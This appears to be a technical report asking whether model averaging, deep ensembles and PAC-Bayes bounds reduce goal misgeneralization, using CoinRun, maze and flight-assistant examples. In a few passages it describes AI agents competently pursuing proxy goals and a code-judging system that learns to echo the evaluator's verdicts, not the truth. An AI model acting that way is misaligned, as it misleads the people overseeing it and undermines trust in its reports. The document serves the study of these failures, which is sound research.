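# Can averaging over models reduce goal misgeneralization?

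## Goal misgeneralization and three ways to average models

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers use to study reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, by the end wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents again. The agents still handled the jumps and enemies well, but they generally ignored the coin and went on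 to the end of the level.

How often this happens is hard to measure, because an agent that runs right will hit plenty of coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and scored 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the gap of 3.63 points. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran the training ten times from different random seeds (a seed fixes a network's starting weights and the other random parts of training) and found that the average reward hardly changed when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline, and their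 agent missed the coin less often than that baseline, so it may have a weak pull towards the coin.

A little variety in training can reduce goal misgeneralization. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the CoinRun work, trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. Going from 0 to 2% cut the rate at which agents skipped the coin for the end wall to roughly a third, and more randomization lowered it further. So the network can learn to go for the coin, but the original training set lacked distinguishing situations, in which the intended goal and some other goal call for different behaviour. So little variety will not always be enough. In a maze task from the same project, with cheese as the reward, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear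 across quite a large region.

### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong reward

"Goal" here describes behaviour. An agent has a goal, for Koch and colleagues, if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, and nobody has to find the goal written down inside the network. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did in the new situation, and compare two explanations of it:

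$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$, and $p(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability of the trajectory for an agent that pursues $R$. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. The $\eta$ terms are prior weights. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns low reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than the right-hand sum.

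In a grid world small enough to compute both sums, the same researchers scored an agent that walked to where the goal used to be. Its path had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means a better fit. Another agent, which wandered after its starting point changed, scored 72 under the goal explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the test correctly classed this as a loss of skill. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the classification relies on watching what the agent does.

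Both failures can occur in a single agent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and that could follow an expert bot during training. When they flipped its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the edge of the map, which was fairly harmless. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot expertly and incurred so many penalties that it did far worse than if it had moved at random, although it could observe each penalty. For this reason, they add to the definition of goal misgeneralization the condition that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, at least after a little tuning.

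Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores highly while doing something nobody wanted. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agent that ran past the coin scored badly on it. Outside a toy game, it can be hard to tell which problem has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Training may have contained few harmful questions, so that the goal "be informative" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the feedback may have favoured such answers. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

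### Several goals fit the same training

In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earn exactly the same reward, so the training data don't determine which one the agent should pursue. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when several functions fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other data. "Go right" is a proxy goal, meaning a goal other than the intended one that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training.

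*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a strict version. Let $U$ be the intended goal and $\tilde U$ another. Training is ambiguous between them if the two goals have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Suppose also that in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. Then a training method that guarantees only a capable agent with optimal behaviour in training may return an agent that pursues $\tilde U$, because such an agent exists and passes every check possible in training. Brown and Young (2026) describe a concrete case in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes that each held one goal object, then tested them in mazes with two. The training objective did not constrain which object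 an agent would go for.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the intended and learned goals don't match perfectly in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. It trained in episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Its training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but an agent with the wrong goal scored well enough that training didn't correct it.

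One of their examples uses no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for three features (cost, number of stops, night flight) that reproduce her past choices. Alice's true weights are $(-1,-5,-3)$, so she likes cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night. The weights $(1,-5,2)$ reproduce her past choices just as well, but they describe someone who prefers to pay more and fly at night. An assistant that learns them will match every training example and may later book the worst flight on offer.

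### Three kinds of averaging

Ordinary training picks one function that fits the training data $D$, while the methods in this report combine many such functions. A network's weights $w$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Given an input $x$, such as an image or a game screen, a network with weights $w$ gives each output $y$, such as a label or the agent's next move, a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$.

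Posterior averaging, also known as Bayesian model averaging, uses every possible setting of the weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

The factor $p(w\mid D)$ is the posterior, the weight given to each candidate after combining a prior $p(w)$ with the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$, which is how well the candidate fits the data times how plausible it was beforehand.

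A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks, each trained separately from its own random seed, and its prediction is the mean of their outputs:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Weight averaging takes the mean one step earlier. It builds a single network from the average of the weights and uses that network's output:

$$p_{\text{wa}}(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\bar w),\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m$$

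The flight assistant's score for a flight is a weighted sum of features, so averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the weights. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the two methods can give quite different results.

Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, which may have millions of weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a deep ensemble approximates it well. Ordinary training is then a very crude approximation that puts the whole posterior on a single point. If we can average only perhaps 10 to 100 points, each should have a lot of posterior mass around it and compute a different function, since a second weight setting that gives the same outputs as the first adds almost nothing to the average. Retraining from new random starts provides such points. Each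 run tends to end in a different basin, a separate region of weights with low training error, and networks from different basins tend to disagree on new inputs. Many methods that are more strictly Bayesian draw all their samples from around one solution, so they average networks that compute nearly the same function.

Wilson and Izmailov checked this on a small regression problem where long sampling runs gave a near-exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than a standard single-basin method, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer still, but drawing more samples from the single basin hardly helped. They also write that one network with the averaged weights of several solutions in a basin can stand in for an ensemble of the networks around it, so only one network has to be run.

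Some researchers object to equating deep ensembles with posterior averages. A posterior average assumes that exactly one candidate is true and averages only because we don't know which. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difference from ordinary ensembling, and adds that posterior averages tend to predict worse than ordinary ensembles. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) answers this objection by arguing that, although some ensembles enlarge the set of candidates by combining them, a deep ensemble only retrains the same architecture, and its members converge on one answer as data accumulate, just as the posterior does. That seems right, but the ensemble gives each of its $M$ members the weight $1/M$, so a function counts in proportion to how often training finds it, which may not match its posterior probability.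 Wilson and Izmailov also concede that an ensemble can sometimes do better than the exact posterior average when training and test data come from different distributions, as they do in goal misgeneralization. Their main argument is about how closely an ensemble matches the posterior average, and it leaves open whether that average favours the intended goal.

### Why averaging might help, and why it might not

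The case for averaging is that chance partly determines which features a model learns to use. Call a feature fragile if it predicts reward or label in training but stops doing so in new situations (many papers call such features spurious, or shortcuts). If several fragile features are available, different training runs may produce models that rely on different ones. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that learn to find a goal object by its colour when its shape would have worked as well, and traced the behaviour to an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which could easily differ in another run. In an average of many such models, a fragile feature that only a few of them use has little influence, while a feature that all of them use keeps its full strength. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*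 (2023) proposes that combining classifiers that rely on diverse spurious features weakens the contribution of each feature. If the features that all models share are mostly the ones the designers intended, the average should pursue a better goal than its typical member does.

Caution is another, more general reason to average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that standard training can settle on one explanation of the data even when another fits equally well, and recommends averaging over all the plausible ones. Shah and colleagues also list Bayesian networks and ensembles among the possible remedies for goal misgeneralization, and suggest deferring to a human where the models disagree.

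In the flight assistant example, averaging the two sets of weights gives $(0,-5,-0.5)$. This removes the false preference for expensive flights, turns the false preference for night flights into a slight dislike, and keeps the aversion to stops that both candidates share. But it also removes Alice's real preference for cheap flights, because only one candidate had it. Averaging keeps what the models have in common, whether or not the designers intended it.

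In CoinRun, the models may all make the same mistake, which averaging would not correct. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. If ten agents each give a probability of 0.95 to moving right, past the coin, the mean probability is also 0.95. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of an agent trained on CoinRun and found signs that it does not represent the coin. Averaging the outputs of networks that do not represent the coin cannot produce a policy that responds to it.

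An exact posterior average does not escape the problem either. For two candidates $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$\frac{p(w_1\mid D)}{p(w_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid w_1)}{p(D\mid w_2)}\cdot\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}$$

and if they fit the training data equally well, the first factor on the right is 1. The prior alone then decides how much weight the intended goal gets, and priors commonly favour whichever candidate is simpler. More levels with the coin at the far end would leave the ratio where it is. Shah and colleagues name this dependence on the prior as a weakness of Bayesian averaging.

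Disagreement between models is not enough for averaging to help. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, both trained in the same run. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When the same team made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, away from the spot the critic rated highest. The actor's goal was to move right and the critic's was to reach the wall, so although their mistakes differed, an average of them would still ignore the coin.

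## What PAC-Bayes theory guarantees, and for which situations

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of learning theory that gives upper bounds on how often a model, or a weighted mix of models, will make mistakes on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory goes back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. Its bounds apply to posterior averages, so they are a natural starting point for proving that averaging leads to the intended goal. The guarantee is strong, but the standard bounds hold only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

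### The terms of the bound

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, state the classic bound up to constant factors. With the constants filled in, a standard version is

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The prior $P$ and the posterior $Q$ are the weights on the candidate models before and after seeing the data. The training error $\hat L(Q)$ is the average fraction of the $n$ training examples that a candidate drawn at random according to $Q$ gets wrong. $L(Q)$ is the same average for new examples from the same source. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples.

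KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are the same. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one candidate $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$, so it is larger for a candidate that looked unlikely beforehand. The other term, $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$, grows as we require more confidence that the bound holds. Dividing by $2n$ makes both terms shrink as the training set grows.

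"Posterior" has a looser meaning here than in the previous section, because $Q$ and $P$ need not be related by Bayes' rule (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so we may choose $Q$ after seeing the data and by any method. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) restates an earlier result that the ordinary Bayesian posterior is the $Q$ that minimizes one bound of this type when the error is the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer).

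$L(Q)$ is the error rate of a predictor that picks a candidate at random each time, whereas an ensemble takes a weighted vote among the candidates. With two options, the vote can be wrong only if at least half the weight is on candidates that are wrong, so the ensemble's error rate is at most $2L(Q)$.

The bound also assumes the training examples are drawn independently from one source. Successive moments in a game are not independent, because what the agent sees next depends on what it just did. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) avoids this problem by counting a whole environment as one example, and derives guarantees for robots that avoid obstacles or grasp objects in new environments. The same approach applies to CoinRun if we count each level as one example and each missed coin as an error.

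### A guarantee for the wrong goal

Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 levels, all with the coin by the end wall, and we want 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$). The prior assigns probability 0.5 to the goal "reach the end" and 0.01 to "take the coin". The remaining 0.49 goes to goals that fail in training. These numbers are invented, though learning methods tend to favour simpler candidates.

Both goals have zero training error. For "reach the end", the divergence is $\ln(1/0.5)=0.69$ and the confidence term is $\ln(2\times100/0.05)=8.29$. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00045, and the square root of that is 0.021. The same calculation for "take the coin" gives 0.025.

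| Candidate goal | Prior | Divergence | Limit on missed coins, 10,000 levels | Limit, 100,000 levels | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the end | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 98% |
| Take the coin | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 2% |

The theory therefore gives nearly the same guarantee for both goals. If one candidate has a fiftieth of the other's prior weight, its guarantee is only 0.4 percentage points weaker. The Bayesian posterior still favours the other candidate by the full factor of 50, because both goals fit the data equally well. Ten times as many levels would tighten both guarantees but leave that factor unchanged.

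Choosing $Q$ to make the bound as tight as possible does not help either, because it puts 98% of the weight on the wrong goal. The 98-to-2 mix has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.51)=0.67$, the lowest of any mix with zero training error.

The guarantee still holds. If we draw another level from the same generator, the coin will be by the wall, and an agent that runs to the end will touch it. But the bound doesn't cover levels with the coin elsewhere, because the generator never produces them. In levels where the agent has to choose between the coin and the end, a candidate drawn from this posterior would choose wrongly 98% of the time, and a weighted vote would do so every time.

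The ambiguity argument in the previous section, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion, that training may return a capable agent with the wrong goal when two goals fit the training equally well. The lemma behind the argument doesn't establish how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method has no preference among the agents that are optimal in training, so it doesn't apply to a method that reliably prefers the intended goal. Bayesian averaging does have a preference, which comes from the prior, but in the example it favors the wrong goal by 50 to 1.

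The same work applies the lemma to a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which differs from the truth when bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Another theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern. Every agent that is optimal on all distributions for the feedback it gets will then reproduce the evaluator's verdicts. Averaging over such agents would change nothing, because none of them gives the honest answer when it differs from the evaluator's verdict.

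### Do the bounds hold for large networks?

A guarantee of about 2% for two hand-picked goals is easy to get. For networks with millions of weights, many researchers long thought that no useful bound was possible. Older theories charge a model class for everything it could fit, and neural networks can fit even random labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes avoids this problem because it charges only for the function that training actually finds. (Wilson also co-wrote the argument that deep ensembles approximate posterior averages.)

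The argument uses a prior that halves a function's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. The bound's penalty for a trained network then depends on the size of its compressed file. To compute the bound, one trains the network with any method, then puts its training error and compressed file size into the formula. Wilson cites a result of this kind for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With at least 95% probability, the network's error rate is at most 16.6%.

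In Wilson's account, networks generalize because they are very flexible but also have a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A very high-order polynomial behaves the same way if training penalizes its higher-order terms increasingly heavily. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but can still pass through every point if the data are noise. This is a good explanation of why a network performs well on more data of the same kind. But a preference among solutions that fit equally well also decides between the two goals in CoinRun, and we can't tell from the account which goal the agent will pursue.

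The method now works for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a model with 4 billion parameters and four kinds of task: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a version with many trainable parameters, then used it to teach a version with very few, and finally rounded each of those parameters to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final model's description length and training reward, so using the larger version does not loosen it. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51% and came within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues say their bounds apply only when the model meets the same distribution in use as in training.

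The theory also cannot explain why some simple tasks are learnable. Livni and Moran consider thresholds on a line: every whole number up to some unknown point has the label −1, and every number above it has the label +1. Any method that picks a threshold consistent with the examples will learn this to within 25% error, with 99% confidence, from fewer than 50 examples, however long the line is. Yet they prove that for every learning algorithm and any number $N$, there is a version of the task where, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence between $Q$ and $P$ exceeds $N$ or the error exceeds 1/4. This is true even if we choose the prior with full knowledge of how the examples are generated.

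The reason is that a good learner must switch from −1 to +1 near the boundary that its examples reveal, and a long enough line has so many places for the switch that no single prior can put reasonable weight on them all. For a line of finite length, Livni and Moran prove that the number of examples a PAC-Bayes proof needs must grow with the length, but the growth they prove is extremely slow. It depends on how many times one must take the logarithm of the number of points to get down to 1, which is only 5 times for a line of $2^{65536}$ points, so the limit matters mostly in principle. It is also a different problem from the one in CoinRun, where the agent has a guarantee but fails in a new situation. Here the learner does well, but PAC-Bayes theory cannot guarantee that it will.

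### Bounds for new situations

Alquier (2021) writes in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that there is "still a lot of work to do" on the case where training and test data come from different distributions. The existing bounds for this case all need extra terms. An early one, from 2013, adds two terms to the training error. The first measures the difference between how much the candidate models disagree with each other on the new data and how much they disagree on the training data. The second depends on the best possible posterior for the new data, which nobody can compute without labels for that data.

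Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, replaced that bound with one whose unknown parts do not depend on $Q$. They start from an identity for tasks with two possible answers. Draw two candidates at random from $Q$. Then the average error is

$$L(Q)=\tfrac12\,d(Q)+e(Q)$$

where $d(Q)$ is the probability that the two disagree and $e(Q)$ is the probability that both are wrong. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, only examples of the new situations. The joint error $e(Q)$ does need labels, so Germain and colleagues carry it over from the training data. In its simplest form, their bound is

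$$L_{\text{new}}(Q)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,d_{\text{new}}(Q)+\beta\,e_{\text{train}}(Q)+\eta$$

The factor $\beta$ is the largest ratio between how common a situation is in the new distribution and how common it was in training. The term $\eta$ covers situations that could never occur in training. It is calculated from the worst error that any candidate could make in those situations, so it can be as large as their share of the new distribution.

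With the 98-to-2 posterior, in levels where the agent must choose between the coin and the end, the two draws disagree with probability $2\times0.98\times0.02$, or about 4%, so disagreement contributes 2 points to the average error. Both draws are wrong with probability $0.98^2$, or 96%, so almost all of the 98% error comes from candidates that make the same mistake. This error doesn't show up in the training data, where $e_{\text{train}}$ is zero. Because such levels never occurred in training, $\eta$ can be as large as 1, which makes the bound useless. Germain and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is small, which is reasonable in their setting because most new examples resemble some training example. That assumption fails for the original CoinRun training set.

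The guarantee improves once training includes a few situations that distinguish the two goals. Suppose that 2% of the training levels have the coin away from the end wall, as in one of the runs by Koch and colleagues, and that "reach the end" misses the coin in all of them. Every type of new level now occurs in training, so $\eta$ is zero, and $\beta$ is 50 because moved coins are 50 times as common in the new levels. "Reach the end" has a training error of 2%, and multiplying this by 50 gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. "Take the coin" has no training error. With 10,000 training levels and 10,000 unlabelled new ones, the sample-based version of the bound limits its error in the new levels to just under 7%, most of which is the allowance for sampling error, also multiplied by 50.

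The ordinary bound would still limit the error of "reach the end" on the training distribution to about 4%, because it covers average error, which can be low even for a candidate that fails every time in a rare situation.

In this example we know exactly how the training and test levels differ, but in practice we usually don't. *ODD* (2025), which estimates a model's accuracy on new data, notes that the divergence between distributions is generally hard to estimate, so such bounds rarely give a usable figure. Researchers still build on them. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes its treatment of changing data from the same line of work.

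Correct labels for the new situations remove most of the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues show that if we choose the model without looking at a labelled sample from the new distribution, the model-complexity term drops out of the bound, leaving only the ordinary sampling error of a test. For 1,000 labelled levels and 95% confidence, that error is about 4 percentage points, whatever the prior. This guarantee is much better than the others, but it requires us to know which new situations to test and what the right behaviour in them is.

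### When disagreement makes an average better

The bounds so far count each candidate's errors separately and ignore that errors can cancel out when predictions are averaged. Masegosa argues that Bayesian averaging has the same problem. For the log loss, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the candidates' losses, and it is lower whenever the candidates differ in the probability they give to the right answer. The Bayesian posterior minimizes a bound on the average of the losses, not the loss of the average prediction, so it concentrates on the single best candidate as data accumulate and stops averaging.

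That is ideal if one candidate is exactly right. Under model misspecification, where no candidate matches the process that produced the data, a mix may do better than any single candidate. For example, suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Candidate A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.3 on the second, and candidate B does the reverse. Each has an average log loss of 0.655. An equal mix of the two gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every input, for a loss of 0.511. But if A were slightly better than B, a Bayesian posterior would eventually put almost all its weight on A and lose most of this gain.

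Masegosa's remedy is a tighter, second-order bound, which subtracts a diversity term:

$$\text{loss of the average}\;\le\;\text{average loss}-V(Q)$$

$$V(Q)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big(p_h(x)-\bar p(x)\big)^2}{2\max_h p_h(x)^2}\right]$$

Here $p_h(x)$ is the probability that candidate $h$ gives to the right answer for example $x$, and $\bar p(x)$ is the average of $p_h(x)$ over candidates. $V(Q)$ is zero when all candidates give the same probabilities. For A and B, $V(Q)$ is 0.056, so the limit falls from 0.655 to 0.599. The version of the bound computed from a training sample again has a KL term for the distance from the prior.

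Masegosa tested this on two image datasets with small networks of 20 hidden units. Members of each ensemble began with identical weights and saw the same data in the same order, so only the diversity term could make them differ. These ensembles predicted better than a single network. Methods that spread $Q$ smoothly around one solution had weaker results and did not beat a single network at classifying CIFAR-10 images.

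Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, applied the idea to much larger networks. They trained the networks in the usual way and then chose only the weight of each network's vote. Their bound uses the "tandem loss", the probability that two networks drawn from $Q$ are both wrong on the same example, which is the joint error $e(Q)$ from above. A weighted vote is wrong only if networks holding at least half the weight are wrong, and then two networks drawn from $Q$ are both wrong with probability at least one quarter. The vote's error is therefore at most four times the tandem loss, plus a sampling term that depends on $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$.

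Plain deep ensembles, with equal weights, did about as well as published Bayesian ensembles on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, an ensemble of 24 networks of one architecture reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a Bayesian ensemble of 10. Optimizing the weights hardly changed the accuracy of these ensembles but made the guarantees much stronger. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.3%, while the measured accuracy was 93.8%. When Hauptvogel and Igel minimized a first-order bound instead, nearly all the weight went to one network.

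Optimizing the weights helped more when some of the networks were poor. Adding earlier snapshots from each training run to the CIFAR-100 ensemble lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0% with equal weights. Optimizing the weights raised it back to 79.3%. The comparison is not quite even, because the optimization needs extra labelled data that the networks have not trained on.

Disagreement raises the limit on the error in Germain and colleagues' bound but lowers it in Masegosa's. The two are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed. Germain and colleagues' bound holds the joint error fixed, so more disagreement means more errors in total. In Masegosa's, each candidate's error rate is fixed, so when candidates disagree more, fewer of their errors coincide, and a vote can correct errors that do not coincide.

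Masegosa's diversity term and the tandem loss both use data from the training distribution, so they can't distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour there. In the original CoinRun levels, "reach the end" and "take the coin" lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, so both quantities are zero for every mix of the two goals. If one minimized either second-order bound, the prior would again determine the weight of each goal. The experiments by Koch and colleagues show that the network can learn to go for the coin, so misspecification is not the problem either. A diversity term could separate the goals only if it used levels in which they lead to different behaviour. Even then, rewarding disagreement would favour a more even mix of the two goals without identifying the intended one.

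## A mathematical model of how averaging weakens fragile features

How much averaging can correct depends on which features each model has learned to use. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, by Yong Lin, Lu Tan and colleagues, gives a mathematical model of this that can be solved by hand. The paper is about classifiers rather than agents, so applying its model to goals takes an extra step.

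In their example, a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which means it predicts the label in new situations as well as in training. The background and the fur are fragile features. If network A learns to use shape and background, and network B learns to use shape and fur, both classify every training photograph correctly.

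Suppose both networks classify a photograph of a brown dog on grass. Network A scores the three classes (dog, cow, camel) at $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$ and predicts "cow" because of the grass. Network B scores them at $(0.4,\,0,\,0.6)$ and predicts "camel" because of the fur. The mean is $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.3)$, which gives the correct prediction, "dog". Both networks use the shape, so averaging leaves its contribution at 0.4. The background and the fur favor different wrong classes, so averaging halves each contribution from 0.6 to 0.3.

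If the brown dog stands on sand instead, both networks score the classes at $(0.4,\,0,\,0.6)$, and so does their average. Averaging also needs at least three classes to correct an example that both networks get wrong. With only two, both networks score the same wrong class higher, so their average does too.

### Counting the ways to fail

The full model has three classes, and each feature has three possible values, one for each class. In training, every feature takes the value for the true class. At test time, invariant features still do, but with probability $p$, each fragile feature independently takes a random one of the three values instead. It therefore takes the correct value with probability $1-2p/3$ and each wrong value with probability $p/3$. At $p=0.9$, these probabilities are 40% and 30%.

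A network uses only the features it has learned. Each of these features adds one point to the class it indicates, and the network predicts the class with the most points. The equal weighting follows from assuming that the features are equally strong and unrelated to each other and that training data are unlimited. With unlimited data, networks make almost no mistakes on the training distribution, so nearly all errors come from broken links.

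Lin and colleagues first take a network with two invariant and three fragile features. Write $q=p/3$ for the chance that a fragile feature points to one particular wrong class. The true class always has at least two points, so a wrong class wins outright only if all three fragile features point to it. This has probability $2q^3$, because there are two wrong classes. If two fragile features point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the true class ties for first place. That has probability $6q^3$, and the network gets half of these cases wrong. The total error is

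$$2q^3+3q^3=5q^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}$$

At $p=0.9$ the error rate is 13.5%, so the accuracy is 86.5%. The paper's proposition gives the accuracy as $1-p^3/9$, or 91.9%, but that formula counts only the errors from ties. The proof in the appendix gives $1-5p^3/27$, which is 86.5% at $p=0.9$, and a simulation gave 86.6%.

Now average this network with another that has learned two different invariant features and three different fragile ones. The true class has at least four points, and there are six fragile features. A wrong class wins outright if all six point to it, or if five do and the sixth points to the other wrong class. Together these have probability $14q^6$. There is a tie if five point to a wrong class and one to the true class, or if four point to one wrong class and two to the other. Half of the ties are errors, which adds $6q^5(1-2q)+15q^6$. The sum is $6q^5+17q^6$, so the accuracy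 is

$$1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729}$$

or 97.3% at $p=0.9$. Averaging two networks has cut the error rate from 13.5% to 2.7%.

The average relies on fragile features as a group just as much as each network does, since they supply three of the five points in each network and six of the ten in the average. But each fragile feature supplies a tenth of the points instead of a fifth, and at least four of them have to point to the same wrong class before the average can fail. A lot of earlier research tried to make networks discard fragile features altogether, but Lin and colleagues note that these methods have done poorly on realistic datasets. Their result suggests that using many more fragile features can be an easier way to improve accuracy.

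Averaging the models raises the average accuracy over random breaks but does not improve the worst case. If all six fragile features of a dog photograph point to "cow", "cow" beats "dog" by six points to four, much as it would win by three to two in a single network. That case is rare in this calculation because the links are assumed to break independently.

### What happens when the networks share features

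For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues replace the counting with an approximation. Let each network use $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ fragile features, and consider the true class's lead over one of the wrong classes. Each invariant feature adds one point to the lead. Each fragile feature adds $(1-2p/3)-p/3=1-p$ points on average, but the actual contribution is random, so the lead varies from case to case by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{n_s}$. Accuracy then rises with the ratio of the average lead to this spread:

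$$t=\frac{n_v+(1-p)\,n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Adding together the scores of two such networks doubles the average lead. If they have no fragile features in common, the spread grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the ratio rises to $\sqrt2\,t$. If they share a fraction $r$ of their fragile features, the general result becomes

$$t_{\text{avg}}=t\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

With complete overlap, $r=1$ and the ratio is $t$ again, so averaging gains nothing. Overlap among the invariant features does not matter here, because each network contributes the same number of invariant points either way. (It does matter for averaging weights, which gives shared features extra influence.)

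In the small example, the gain from averaging quickly disappears as the models share more fragile features. Lin and colleagues work out the cases with no shared fragile feature and with one, and the same counting gives the results for the other two.

| Fragile features shared, out of 3 | Error of the average, with $q=p/3$ | Error at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6q^5+17q^6$ | 2.70% |
| 1 | $4q^4+9q^5$ | 5.43% |
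| 2 | $2q^3+5q^4$ | 9.45% |
| 3 | $5q^3$ | 13.50% |

A single shared feature doubles the error because it counts twice in the average. Fewer separate links then have to break before a wrong class can get the highest score.

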